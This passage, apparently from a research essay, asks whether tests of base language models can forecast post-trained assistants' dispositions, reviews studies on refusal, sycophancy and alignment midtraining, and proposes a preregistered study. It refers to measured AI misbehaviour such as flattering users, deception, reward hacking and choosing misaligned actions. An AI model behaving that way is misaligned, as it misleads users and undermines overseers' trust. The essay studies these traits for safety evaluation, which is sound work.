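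Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned.

However, the base scores didn't show these differences in advance. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the scores on a scale from −1 to 1 were:

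| | OLMo-7B | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Developer's fine-tuned version | −0.32 | 0.50 |

When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones. Something in the base model therefore determined the direction, but both base scores are close to zero and have the opposite sign to most of their post-trained versions.

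A hidden difference can also last beyond supervised fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One copy's tokens came from ordinary web text, and another's came from discussions of harmful requests and unsafe answers. They then gave all six copies identical post-training.

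After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. Preference training on general data then reduced refusal in all the copies, by 32 points in the web-text copy and 24 in the safety-text copy. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning and in a second model family. It nearly vanished when the amount of extra text was tiny compared with the earlier pretraining, so it may be small in a fully trained model.

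Other experiments suggest that post-training can replace a base model's tendencies with ones that depend on the training data. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that share by only one point but increased support for immigration by 15 points.

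Later preference training usually changed the stances little, because the preferred and rejected responses in the standard data expressed nearly the same values. However, SimPO, one of the three methods tested, increased supportive answers about climate change by 27 points.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is a more direct test. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, one on their documents about misaligned AI, and one on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning post-training, mostly on maths and code, with no safety training.

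On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies stayed in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most of the chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception and harmful advice, the two copies trained on extra documents did about equally well. In one test, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens of extra documents may be too few, and the experiment covers only one kind of text. Still, a forecast based on the two-option questions would have predicted differences in agent behavior that the experiment did not find.

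For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning, with the usual Gemini data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on tests of refusal, rule-breaking and reward hacking, so later stages of post-training seem to add little for these models. But the team did not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, which would require fine-tuning the Gemini base models on other data, or other base models on the Gemini data.

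### How much could any base test explain?

If each recipe shifts every base model's score by the same amount, a post-trained score is the sum of an average, a base effect and a recipe effect. The table shows two invented cases, each with two base models and two recipes. Each score is the share of answers in which an assistant flatters the user.

| Base model and recipe | Bases differ most | Recipes differ most |
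|---|---|---|
| Base A, recipe 1 | 75% | 65% |
| Base A, recipe 2 | 65% | 45% |
| Base B, recipe 1 | 35% | 55% |
| Base B, recipe 2 | 25% | 35% |

In the middle column, the choice of base moves the score 20 points up or down from the average of 50%, and the recipe moves it by 5 points. The variances are 0.20² = 0.04 and 0.05² = 0.0025. If we know the base but not the recipe, our best forecast is 70% for A and 30% for B, which is always off by 5 points. The highest share of variance that any base measurement can explain is

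base variance / (base variance + recipe variance) = 0.04 / 0.0425 = 94%

In the last column, the base moves the score by 5 points and the recipe by 10, so the variances are 0.0025 and 0.01. The best forecasts are 55% and 45%, and each is always off by 10 points. The ceiling is 0.0025 / 0.0125, or 20%, and the highest possible correlation is its square root, 0.45.

An unreliable base test lowers the highest possible correlation further, multiplying it by the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.6 reduces a correlation of 0.45 to about 0.35, so the test explains only 12% of the variance. Doubling the test's length would raise its reliability to 0.75 and the correlation to 0.39. More testing could not raise the correlation above 0.45, because the remaining variance depends on the post-training recipe, which base-model measurements don't capture.

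The formula leaves out interactions, which occur when a recipe affects some base models more than others. Interactions also lower the ceiling, and they are common even for capabilities. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten base models on each of ten datasets and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Five principal components explained more than 90% of the variance in the gains, so the gains followed a few common patterns. But two datasets with similar effects on one model could have quite different effects on another. Harada and colleagues don't report how much of the variance came from each of the base model, the dataset and their interaction.

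### Measured shares

For dispositions, the best estimate of these shares comes from Chang and colleagues. The pretraining data and the particular pretraining run together accounted for 81% of the variance in how often their models failed to refuse, so the highest possible correlation for a base test is 0.9, or 0.7 with a reliability of 0.6. But their recipes differed only in the order of the examples, so the 81% applies to a developer that uses one recipe for all its models. The differences between data mixtures were also small, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the researchers compared one model from each of two mixtures, the order was the opposite of that in the full averages in 23% of cases.

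*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) tested BERT, an older kind of language model, on capability tasks. The random seed for fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance in results on individual questions as the seed for pretraining. Changing the fine-tuning recipe would presumably add to this variance.

Itzhak and colleagues varied both the base model and the instruction data, but they report how well the models cluster, not how much of the variation each factor explains. If their analysis covered 12 to 14 models, one of their clustering measures implies that the base model explained about a fifth of the variation in bias scores and the instruction data about an eighth. Random groupings of the models would explain 8% to 10% of it. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, as they conclude, but most of the variation came from neither alone.

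Huang and Cai's sycophancy scores also contain a small grid, since Meta, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 each post-trained both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The base model accounts for 39% of the variance in those six scores, the recipe for 34% and their interaction for 27%. These shares are very rough, and each recipe may have differed somewhat between the two sizes. The base score would have been misleading anyway, because the less sycophantic base model produced the more sycophantic assistants on average.

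These figures suggest that, at best, a developer could forecast its own models much more accurately than an outsider could by comparing models from many developers. The evidence is too thin to quantify the difference.

### A study that would test the method

A convincing test would apply several recipes to base models from many families. For example, researchers could take a small and a large base model from each of 12 families and post-train each with four recipes and two random seeds per recipe, producing 192 post-trained models. That number is realistic, since Harada and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, they trained most of them on only 1,000 examples, and a full recipe would take far more compute.

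The post-training recipes should vary as much as real developers' recipes do in their instruction data, safety data, and amount of reinforcement learning. Families also need a strict definition. Harada and colleagues' pool includes Chinese-Llama3 and Llama3-Swallow, which other developers made by continuing to pretrain Llama 3, so these two models and Llama 3 should count as one family.

The researchers would measure several dispositions in every base model and every assistant, such as yielding to an objection, choosing a misaligned action, and refusing harmful and harmless requests. They would use several prompt wordings for each test to estimate its reliability. They could also measure reward hacking on agent tasks, but only in the assistants.

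The grid would show the ceiling before anyone looked at the base scores. The researchers would then compare two forecasts for each disposition. The first would use the recipe, the number of parameters and the base model's capability score, and the second would add the base model's disposition score. The second forecast would have to be more accurate, because otherwise the disposition test would add no information beyond ordinary benchmarks. Partial correlations address the same concern.

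The researchers would test the forecasts by holding out one whole family at a time, because related models aren't independent and the 192 models count as roughly 12 observations. They should also hold out one recipe at a time and forecast its results from the other three, because an outsider usually doesn't know the next developer's recipe.

Researchers should publish their formulas, and the result they would count as success, before post-training the models. Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in advance, and Chang and colleagues fixed both their predictions and the rules for interpreting them before each experiment. Researchers studying dispositions could then apply the same formulas to model families released after their study.

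A reasonable standard for success would be that the base disposition score lowers the error in at least 10 of the 12 held-out families. If the score were useless and each family were like a coin toss, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The improvement should also be large enough to matter, for example from an average error of 10 points to 7. The ceiling would help explain a failure:

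| Ceiling | Does the base disposition score help? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The method works for this disposition |
| High | No | The base model matters, but this test misses what matters about it |
| Low | No | The recipe decides, so developers should test after supervised fine-tuning instead |

The OLMo and T5 results fit the second row, at least for belief bias. Where that row applies, researchers could briefly fine-tune each base model on the same small dataset and test the result. Different dispositions could well fall in different rows, and averaging across dispositions would hide this.

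If the base score improves predictions for held-out model families but not for held-out post-training recipes, developers could use the method to forecast their own models, but a safety institute couldn't use it to forecast other organizations' models.
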